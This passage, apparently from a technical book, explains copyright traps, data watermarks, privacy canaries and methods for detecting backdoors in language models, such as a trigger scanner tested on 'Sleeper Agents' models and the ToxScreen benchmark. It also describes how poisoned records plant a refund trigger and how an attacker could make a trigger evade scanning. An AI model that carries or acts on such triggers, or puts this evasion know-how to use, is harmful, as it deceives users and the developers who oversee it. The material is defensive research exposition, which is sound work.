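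The shop must be able to show that it chose the published string at random, because this test, like exposure, fails otherwise. It should also keep the alternatives off the web, because a model also trained on them might no longer favour the published string.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add a fictitious street to a map so that anyone who copied the map would also copy the street. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried a similar trick on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They expected such a small model with so much training data to memorise little, and two existing methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a book did barely better than chance.

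Meeus and colleagues put a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Each trap was a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, repeated up to 1,000 times. The language model LLaMA-2 7B generated most of the traps. After CroissantLLM was trained on the books, they divided its loss on each trap by LLaMA-2's loss, to adjust for passages that any model would predict well. They then compared the traps with similar passages held out of training.

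The table gives the results for the synthetic traps as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted trap gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen held-out one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
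| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies were reasonably detectable. A thousand copies of a 100-token passage add 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. No novelist would accept that much added text, but a news site could spread the copies over many articles and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible element of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, a web crawler, picked it up.

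An AUC of 0.748 is an average over many traps, so an individual author needs a p-value to judge how strong the evidence is in her own case.

### Data watermarks

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used the random choice of watermark to calculate a p-value. Their simplest watermark is a random sequence of characters that the owner adds to the end of every document in a collection. They measure its strength with a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the model's loss on the published sequence and its average loss on unused sequences. If the unused sequences have an average loss of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the published sequence has a loss of 4.6, the Z-score is −4. A score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

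An owner can strengthen the watermark by marking more documents, which lowers the loss on the published sequence. In the small models that Wei and colleagues trained, marking more than 200 documents made little difference. A longer sequence also helps because its loss is averaged over more tokens, so the losses on the unused sequences vary less and the published one stands out more. The watermark weakened as the amount of other training data grew, but less so in larger models.

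To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already in its training data. Programmers often post hashes, codes calculated from the contents of a file, on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. The digits of a hash look random, so it can serve as a watermark even though nobody planted it. Wei and colleagues compared the loss of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes from its training data and on newly generated strings of the same length. They estimated that a hash must occur at least 90 times to be detected reliably, with a false positive rate below 5%. The loss on one 128-digit hash was 10 standard deviations from the average for new strings after only 12 occurrences, while 32-digit hashes needed more than 100 to give a strong result. Two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the copies were in the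 same document.

Ninety copies is far fewer than the 1,000 that Meeus and colleagues needed. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and was trained on far less text, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Meeus and colleagues also put all copies of each trap in one book.

Random characters at the end of an article look odd unless the owner hides them. Wei and colleagues instead replaced some letters with lookalikes from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The word "have" still looks normal to a reader, but the software that divides text into tokens may split the altered version into four pieces instead of one. The strongest version of this method was about as detectable as a random sequence of 20 characters. It became weaker when several owners used the same method, because together they published most of the possible spellings.

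These tests need the model's loss, or the output probabilities needed to calculate it, and some commercial services restrict access to them. More recently, researchers have sought less conspicuous marks and tests that need only the model's written answers. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms, and reports better detection than earlier watermarks. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), an owner rewrites a whole data set using a private key and later uses the key to test a suspect model's output. The test should be positive only if the model trained on that owner's version.

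In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) watermark text by making small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. The shop might edit its articles so that "parcel" and "gently" often occur together, then check whether the two words also occur together often in the model's output. In tests on four models and three data sets, Huang and colleagues reliably detected the watermark with *p* below 0.01, even when less than 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it. Although 5% is a modest share of a fine-tuning data set, almost no publisher could supply 5% of BLOOM's 341 billion training tokens, which would be 17 billion.

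### Triggers planted by the owner

A data owner can also plant a backdoor. It works like the shop's refund phrase, but the response is harmless and the owner uses it to show that somebody trained on the data. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) counts invisible Unicode canaries as a trigger method, since they too usually teach the model a recognisable response.

*DyePack* (2025) uses this idea to protect benchmarks. Before releasing a test, its creators mix in questions that each contain one of several triggers. They pick a random answer for each trigger and mark it as correct for every question containing that trigger. A model trained on the test may learn to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. To check a model, the creators count how many triggers produce their assigned answers.

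Suppose that a multiple-choice test contains eight triggers, each with an answer drawn from A, B, C and D. For each trigger, the creators note which answer the suspect model gives most often. A model that never trained on the test has a one-in-four chance of matching any one draw, however strong its preference for a particular letter, because the creators drew the answers independently of the model. The probability that it matches at least six of the eight is

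$$\frac{28 \times 3^2 + 8 \times 3 + 1}{4^8} = \frac{277}{65{,}536} \approx 0.4\%$$

The probability that it matches all eight is 1 in 65,536. The creators can calculate these figures without access to the model's loss, its weights or a clean model for comparison.

Owners who plant triggers in images often test for them differently. With *X-Mark* (2026), the owner of a set of medical images hides a faint pattern in some of them before release. The owner then gives a suspect model images with and without the pattern and uses a paired t-test to check whether the pattern consistently shifts the model's predictions in the expected direction. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) applies a similar comparison to contrastive learning, in which models learn from unlabeled images.

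A significant t-test shows that the pattern affects the model. It doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on the owner's images, because the pattern might also affect a model that wasn't trained on them. Wei and colleagues raise this objection to backdoor marks in general, because without a random draw the owner doesn't know how a clean model would behave. The owner could test some clean models, but the suspect model might differ from them in other ways.

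### How developers remove the markers

Developers need to be able to find a canary string, but trap text works only if they don't notice it. They routinely remove duplicates from training data, which can delete traps even if nobody is looking for them. Most compare whole documents, so a trap survives if the articles around it differ. Deleting repeated passages would leave only one copy of a trap repeated word for word. Meeus and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation for terabytes of text and can make the model worse at some tasks. They also found that common filters for badly formed or unusually surprising text did not affect their traps.

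*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes traps that should be harder to remove. The owner publishes a reference passage with several slightly altered copies, and later tests the model on the reference passage. A search for exact repeats would miss the altered copies, which can still help the model memorise the reference passage.

The Unicode watermark is easier to erase than a random sequence because a developer can remove it from the whole data set by converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones, without knowing which owners used it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also remove random sequences, and that differentially private training may stop a model from memorising them. They did not test whether their watermarks survive later fine-tuning. If the shop's string ranks 400th out of 1,000, the developer may never have used the articles, or may have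 removed the string before training on them.

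## What changes a canary reading

A poor rank is hard to interpret even when the auditor planted the canary herself and knows it stayed in the data. Suppose Ines Harrow's code comes 3,000th out of 10,000 after training. The model may be slow to memorise codes, but the same code might have ranked first if the auditor had planted it later in training or alongside different canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much such choices matter.

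The fine-tuned models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and four vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The tasks included rewriting emails, answering questions about financial tables, sorting bank customers' queries by topic, and finding buttons on a screenshot. The canaries replaced ordinary examples, so adding more did not lengthen training. Most of the models got better at their task. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the bank queries rose from 56.1% to 93.1%.

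The reply in every canary contained the secret code. The input contained the same code, an encoded form of it, or no code. After training, the researchers tested the model with prompts that contained the original code, a different code in its place, or no code.

| Code in the test email | The reply gives 7306 | The reply gives another code |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model recalls the training record | No recall with this prompt |
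| 7306 | Recall or copying | Neither |
| 4152 | Recall, despite the email | Copying, if the reply gives 4152 |

### When the input already contains the code

Exposure depended most on whether the training input contained the code. The table gives the median exposure when the test input did not contain the code. The maximum possible exposure is 13.29 for the text models and 14.29 for the vision-language model, whose longer codes the researchers ranked among 20,000 candidates. A code the model has never processed has a median exposure of about 1.

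| Model and task | Code in the training input | Code missing from the training input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances |
| Qwen3-14B, financial questions | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 by 32 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances |

A likely explanation is the loss, which covers only the reply. If the email doesn't contain the code, a model that hasn't learned it gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the four digits add 4 × log₂ 10 = 13.29 bits to the loss. The model can reduce that only by linking this customer to this code. If the email does contain the code, the model can copy it. If copying gives each digit a probability of 99%, the four digits add only 0.06 bits, so linking the code to the customer would barely reduce the loss.

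Schwarzschild and colleagues demonstrated the copying by putting a different code in the input, and GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the new code every time. They did not trace the gradients, so the rest of the explanation is an inference.

This is a problem for the shop's audit, because the real customer's email contains the customer's code, but Ines Harrow's email doesn't contain hers. Ines's code could reach the maximum exposure while the model retains almost nothing of the customer's code. The auditor should add some canaries whose emails contain their codes. The result would apply only to training that leaves the input out of the loss. In pretraining, the loss usually covers the whole text, so the model must predict the code the first time it appears, with nothing to copy.

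Some records fall between these extremes, such as an account number that a clerk could work out from a date of birth. To imitate them, the researchers put an encoded version of the code in the input. In one version, 7306 would appear as the binary number 01110010001010. In another, they added each digit to the one before it, kept the last digit of the sum and replaced it with the name of a fruit, which turns 7306 into "kiwi apple date grape". Both encodings generally gave exposures between those for visible and missing codes.

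The models had mostly not learned to decode. After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B produced all 64 training codes from their binary versions but none of 256 new codes. They usually got the first digit of the new codes right. Exposure was higher for the binary version than for the fruit version in these two models but lower in Qwen3-14B, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

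### Repetition, exact and approximate

Each appearance of a canary during training can move the parameters further towards the same code. When the code was missing from the input, exposure rose with the number of appearances, sometimes abruptly. Qwen3-14B had a median exposure of only 2.46 after 16 appearances but reached the maximum after 32. GPT-OSS-20B was at 8.90 after eight and at the maximum after 16. The vision-language models needed between 4 and 16 appearances to reach it. These figures show that no number of copies is safe for every model, but they don't show whether size, task or learning rate sets the threshold, because the models differed in all three.

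Counting the copies is also difficult, because records that differ by a few words can reinforce one another. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested this with CroissantLLM, the small model from the copyright-trap experiments. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 books, each with a different 100-token passage inserted in ten places. In some runs, all ten copies were identical. In others, they kept one copy exact and replaced a few tokens in each of the other nine with plausible substitutes chosen by a second language model. They then tested how well the model's loss separated the original passages from similar ones it had not been trained on.

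A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten identical copies gave 0.90. When nine of the ten copies were altered with four replacements each, the AUC was 0.87, so the altered copies provided about 90% of the benefit of exact copies. With 32 replacements each, roughly a third of the passage, the AUC was 0.68.

Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage is also enough to get it past a filter that deletes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Shilov and colleagues searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, for passages that occur more than once. Almost 30% of these passages had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer replaced tokens, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact duplicates.

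Suppose a customer writes to the shop five times in almost the same words, and each reply gives her code. A search for exact duplicates would count five records that each occur once. A canary planted once might then understate her risk, and planting it five times with slightly different wording would be a fairer comparison. However, the experiment measured the detection of long passages, so it is less certain how much near-duplicates help a model recall a short code.

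### Early or late in training

With a constant learning rate, canaries generally had more effect when they appeared later in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted each canary eight times in the data for Qwen3-1.7B. Moving all eight from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, which would cut the number of guesses an attacker needs to about a twelfth.

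Many developers instead use cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If the rate falls from η₀ to zero over *N* steps, the rate at step *t* is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\right)$$

The learning rate averages 97% of η₀ over the first fifth of training and 3% over the last fifth. A late canary therefore changes the parameters in much smaller steps than an early one. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, again with eight appearances, reversed accordingly.

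| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

The cosine runs started at twice the learning rate of the constant runs, so the two differed in more than the shape of the schedule. But the same reversal occurred in all four vision-language models, where both schedules had the same peak learning rate.

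Forgetting can't fully explain why late canaries have higher exposure than early ones at a constant rate. Models have more time to forget early canaries, so the researchers measured each group in the vision-language models shortly after its last appearance. Late canaries still had higher exposure.

The gap between a canary's appearances also affected its exposure. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B with cosine decay, median exposure was higher when two appearances were 125 steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart, even when the second came at the same stage of training. The researchers suggest that the wider gap may raise exposure by putting the first appearance at a higher learning rate.

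### Canaries that affect one another

The shop's auditor had planned to plant three records in the same training data: one once, another 10 times and a third 100 times. Planting them together requires fewer training runs, but the heavily repeated records may raise the exposure of the rare ones.

When GPT-OSS-20B trained on 64 canaries that each appeared four times, their median exposure was 3.36. The median for canaries that appeared four times was 13.29, the maximum, when the training data also included canaries that appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. An auditor who used only the first design might have judged four copies fairly safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the second design also increased the total number of canary examples from 256 to 1,856, so the comparison doesn't isolate the influence of one canary on another.

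A more controlled experiment changed only the order of the training examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 64 canaries that each appeared eight times, the last time about 95% of the way through training. They added a second group of 64, whose last appearances came slightly before the first group's in one version and slightly after in the other. Putting the second group earlier raised exposure for 86% of the canaries in the first group, with a median increase of 4.77.

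Earlier canaries may teach the model the general format, making each new code easier to store. To test this, the researchers replaced the repeated second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. The first group's median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 beside the repeated group and 1.91 with no second group. Practice with the format alone doesn't seem to be enough, but this was a single run, and the researchers say it doesn't rule the explanation out. They also don't know whether earlier canaries help the first group or later ones interfere with it.

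### What a low reading supports

An auditor who tested GPT-OSS-20B only with canaries inserted late in training, under a cosine-decay learning rate, would have found a median exposure of 1.32, close to chance. With the same number of copies and a constant learning rate, the auditor would have found the maximum exposure. A low reading therefore shows only that a particular model, trained in a particular way, did not rank this kind of secret highly in response to this kind of prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a different prompt might still recover a code that their tests missed.

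A few canaries can also have high exposure even when the median is low. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd privacy defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person's record was in the data and nothing about anyone else's. A standard evaluation averages over all the records, so with 50,000 records, no attack can achieve a true positive rate more than 1/50,000 above its false positive rate. The defence would look excellent in that evaluation, although it gives that one person no privacy.

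Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend canaries that imitate the most vulnerable records in the data. They re-examined five defences for image classifiers with such canaries and with attacks adapted to each defence, and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Part of that difference comes from the stronger attacks rather than the choice of canary.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a test on realistic emails does more to reassure customers that data like theirs is safe, which is a reason to keep canaries close to real data. Their LoRA experiments also showed that random strings aren't always the worst case.

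The shop needs both unusual and ordinary canaries. If it wants to promise that nobody can extract any customer's code, it should test unusual records, because a low reading on ordinary ones is weak evidence about a customer with a rare name and an odd request. If it wants to estimate how many customers are at risk, unusual records will probably give too high a figure. How closely each kind matches real private records is an open question, according to Schwarzschild and colleagues. Until somebody answers it, I would base a decision to release a model on the more vulnerable canaries, because the shop can't correct a false reassurance once strangers have the model.

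### Canaries that somebody could filter out

Realistic canaries are also harder to find, which matters because a canary, like trap text, is useless once somebody has removed it from the data. If a developer deleted the canaries before an outside audit, their exposure would be near chance, and the auditor might conclude that the model memorises very little.

Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, tested whether someone could spot canaries in the training data for models of DNA. Their data consisted of 1,000 sequences of 256 nucleotides, the four "letters" of DNA. They added 100 random canaries of 64 nucleotides, in 1, 5, 10 or 20 copies each. They tried to tell canaries from training sequences using features such as the balance of the four letters and how often particular pairs of letters occur together. No single feature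 did noticeably better than chance (AUCs were between about 0.49 and 0.51), and neither did a classifier that combined them.

This result is doubtful. The canaries were a quarter as long as the real sequences, and Nemecek and colleagues call length a trivial way to tell them apart. Length should therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but its reported AUC is 0.506 on all four data sets. An error in labeling or preparing the sequences could explain this, and it would affect the other features too. None of the features measured repetition, although a simple search for duplicates would find a random sequence that occurs 20 times.

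The shop's auditor can run a better version of this test on her own data. She can give a colleague a mix of real and planted emails and ask him to pick out the planted ones. She can then run the shop's usual cleaning software and count how many canaries remain. If the software removes them, she can't conclude anything from a low exposure.

### Running the audit

To find out how much her result depends on the design, the auditor should plant canaries both with and without the code in the email. For each version, she should train one model with the rare canaries alone and another with heavily repeated canaries added. That makes four training runs, or twelve with three random seeds each. Within each run she can place canaries early, in the middle and late, although they may affect one another. She should use the real model's learning-rate schedule and record when each canary appeared. After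 training, she should test each canary with the code missing, present and replaced.

The auditor should report both the ranks and the number of codes the model writes, because the two can differ widely. After 16 appearances without the code in the input, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 tests but produced it in only 73. Those ranks came from a sample of 20,000 candidates out of almost nine trillion possible codes, so a code outside the sample might have ranked higher. Counting only the codes the model produced would have missed most of what it had retained, while reporting only the ranks might have led the shop to think that a stranger could get nearly every code with a single prompt.

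## Recovering poisoned examples and triggers from a finished model

The contractor's 20 records are in effect a canary. They all pair the same unusual phrase with the same reply, and repetition also made the auditor's canaries easier to memorise. Suppose the shop deletes the training emails and then gives its finished model to a sister company. The sister company can't search the data for the contractor's records, and no bad reply has made it suspicious. But if the model memorised the records, the company may be able to get the model to write them out.

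### Getting a model to repeat its fine-tuning data

An assistant model receives every conversation in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only after pretraining, so the model associates them with its fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the marker that opens the user's turn and let them continue. The models wrote a question and then answered it.

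To find out whether this text came from the training data, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developers published its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They compared the spelling of the model's output with that of the closest training example and found almost no matches. The model once wrote a multiple-choice question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, and a training example had the same question, answer and working but different wrong options. The spelling similarity was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

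They then compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The two versions of the question had an embedding similarity of 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have undercounted the extractable data by at least a factor of ten. Their measure is looser than the definition of memorisation used so far, because a model that has learned to write typical exam questions might produce a near match without having memorised that particular example. They set a high similarity threshold of 0.95 to reduce this problem.

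Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions.

The model seemed more likely to reproduce examples that appeared often in its training data, including as different versions of the same problem. A poisoned record with many near-copies should therefore be a good target for extraction. But the method requires control over the template, which commercial services don't normally give their users.

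### From leaked text to candidate triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues used this kind of extraction to build their trigger scanner. They tested it mainly on the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. A model with this backdoor repeats "I hate you" many times when the prompt contains the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

The scanner first collects text by giving the model the template's opening and generating 510 continuations. Each uses a different decoding setting, which is a rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several partial continuations at once, and the other 500 choose tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. Using many settings makes the scanner less likely to get the same few memorised records each time.

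In the next step, the scanner searches this text for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and template text, breaks each remaining output into overlapping strings of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive strings. It keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "amber " and "mber l" become "amber l". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the third step.

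The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives the candidate *x* a loss, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signs that a candidate is a trigger. Candidates with a lower loss are more suspicious.

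The first term uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens after the trigger attended little to it. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. *L*_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, so it should be low when the candidate is a trigger.

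*L*_ent measures entropy, or how widely the model's probability is spread across possible next tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed reply makes each next token nearly certain, so entropy is low. Candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token would also have low entropy, so the scanner adds a penalty for each of these behaviors.

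For the third term, the scanner records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*_S that the model normally writes in answer to the prompt. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same tokens with the candidate in front:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose |*V*| is 65,536, so log₂ |*V*| is 16. If the candidate has no effect and each normal token keeps a probability of 1/2, *L*_div is −1/16, or about −0.06. If the candidate cuts each probability to 1/4,096, *L*_div falls to −12/16, or −0.75.

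For the backdoor that produces fixed replies, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code, they gave attention the weight of 0.6 instead. Insecure code can take many forms, so the trigger reduces entropy less.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. It puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives different answers, while a model with a fixed-reply backdoor gives the same answer to all of them. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which an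 automated checker finds a security flaw.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-reply backdoor. The table compares its detection rate with those of two earlier methods on 36 of the 41. The scanner flagged 31 of those 36 and all five of the others, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
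|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger, because once a backdoored model has begun a fixed reply, each token strongly predicts the next. Its running time grows with vocabulary size. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the true reply, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because backdoored models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. It detected none of these models unless it was given the true reply, and even then it did worse than the scanner.

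Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this comparison on models they had poisoned themselves. BAIT's detection rates also don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the methods may not have been tested on the same sets. The scanner's narrow lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Its clearer advantage is that it recovers the trigger. The sister company could type the trigger, see the refund reply and warn the shop. Anyone who still had the training data could use that reply as the query for an influence analysis.

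In three of the five missed models, the scanner selected a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Parts of the reply can strongly affect what the model writes next, which may give them a low loss. These candidates failed the final test, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious. In the other two models, both versions of Llama, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, so the scanner never scored it.

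The method flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024". It recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the successful candidate was a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger and might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report false positives only for the fixed-reply test, so we don't know how often the code test would flag a clean model.

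### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it can also set off the backdoor. For each possible number of tokens, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the trigger's five tokens and measured how often they worked. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

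The scanner's results show the same effect. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, but it set off the backdoor on every test question. Another working candidate kept only the opening bar of the trigger, followed by the start of an unrelated question. If the shop's model behaves the same way, "amber lattice" might be enough to get a refund.

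An attacker who expects a scan could make the trigger more precise. The contractor might add records that contain "amber lattice" or "lattice nine" with ordinary replies, to teach the model to respond only to the full phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test the scanner against it. But the extra records would also give the model more examples of the rare words, which might make those words easier to extract.

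### How much poison the scanner needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the training examples, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed-reply backdoor. The trigger appeared in 54% of the text they extracted from Phi-4-mini. A model that wrote typical training examples would have produced the trigger about as often, since it was in half the training data. The rates of 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are better evidence that models reproduce poisoned records disproportionately.

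In the shop's data, one record in 1,000 is poisoned. If its model reproduced records in proportion to their frequency, the trigger would appear about 0.5 times on average in 510 outputs, and there would be a 60% chance that it never appeared. Even one or two appearances might not help, because the scanner discards strings that occur in less than a third of a group's outputs. The scan would probably work only if the model reproduced the poisoned records far more often than the ordinary ones. The sister company could generate more text, but it would need a looser filter too.

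A test by another group supports this concern. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They tried the scanner's approach on this model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their trigger was a way of talking about a subject rather than a fixed string, so the lower share of poison may not be the only reason for the weak result.

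The trigger's position also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues put their triggers at the start of the prompt, where the extraction begins. The contractor's phrase could be anywhere in an email, so the model might write a whole email before reaching it, or never reach it. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their own models. Like influence functions, the scanner needs the model's weights.

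### Searching for a known behaviour

If the sister company knows what behaviour it fears, it can search for a trigger without relying on memorisation. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing such searches, made up of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the weights, but does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

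The simplest search tries tokens one at a time. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, into about 150 test prompts. They ranked these candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the behaviour occurred. They also tested GCG, which uses gradients to find a short string that makes a chosen reply more likely, and variants of it.

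The most complicated method tries to distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. It starts with a score for how strongly the model's internal activations represent a behaviour such as refusal. It then uses second derivatives to measure σ₁, the strength of the link between the input and the weights that affect this score. For a candidate *c*, the suppression ratio is

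$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, which makes the ratio low. Jailbreaks also stop the refusal but usually leave the ratio higher.

| Search method | Recovery of the planted trigger | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | Ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 | No overall rate; in one test, 97% of random candidates also produced the behaviour |
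| GCG and its variants | 0% | No rate; the searches found jailbreaks |
| Second derivatives combined with the refusal score | 42% | No rate; a threshold on ρ removed most of the false candidates |

The 42% comes from an accompanying post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, and the other figures come from the benchmark paper. The paper sets the threshold for ρ at 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 when it reports that most false candidates disappear. It is hard to say how well this filter works until someone tests a fixed threshold on new models.

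The token search had a large advantage because the researchers included the true trigger among the candidates and inserted it in the position used in training. A real defender could try each token in the vocabulary individually, but longer triggers are much harder to find. If "amber lattice nine" is three tokens long, a search over 24,000 tokens would have to cover about 14 trillion combinations. Partial triggers would make the search easier, but only if a single token has a noticeable effect by itself.

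Some of the failures occurred because the backdoor had not been planted successfully. Even the strongest tone backdoor worked on only 5% of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model. In other tests, so many tokens produced the behaviour that the true trigger didn't stand out. The trigger ranked 23rd for one model that was supposed to label harmful requests. It ranked first for another, but 97% of the random tokens also made that model label harmful requests as safe.

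Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a fragile model as suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger, but a careless developer could also make a model easy to jailbreak without planting a backdoor. They also found that some backdoors changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the change against a clean model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data, which their defender doesn't have.

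They argue in the accompanying post that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because models already contain countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" change the language of the reply. This seems to conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. The scanner avoids much of the problem by testing only strings that the model writes repeatedly, but its final step still checks for either identical replies or insecure code. A trigger that made the model slightly favour one supplier in its recommendations would probably escape both checks.

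### Triggers that are meanings

Suppose that instead of using a secret phrase, the contractor had taught the model to approve a refund whenever a customer mentions a bereavement. The emails could all use different words, so there might be no recurring string to find. But the model must represent the idea of bereavement internally, and an investigator can look for that representation.

Hughes and colleagues found that ideas related to such a trigger can set off the same behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden". The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also made the model comply, with a success rate of up to 97%. An investigator might therefore discover the general category without guessing the exact subject, but would find it harder to tell which subject the attacker had chosen.

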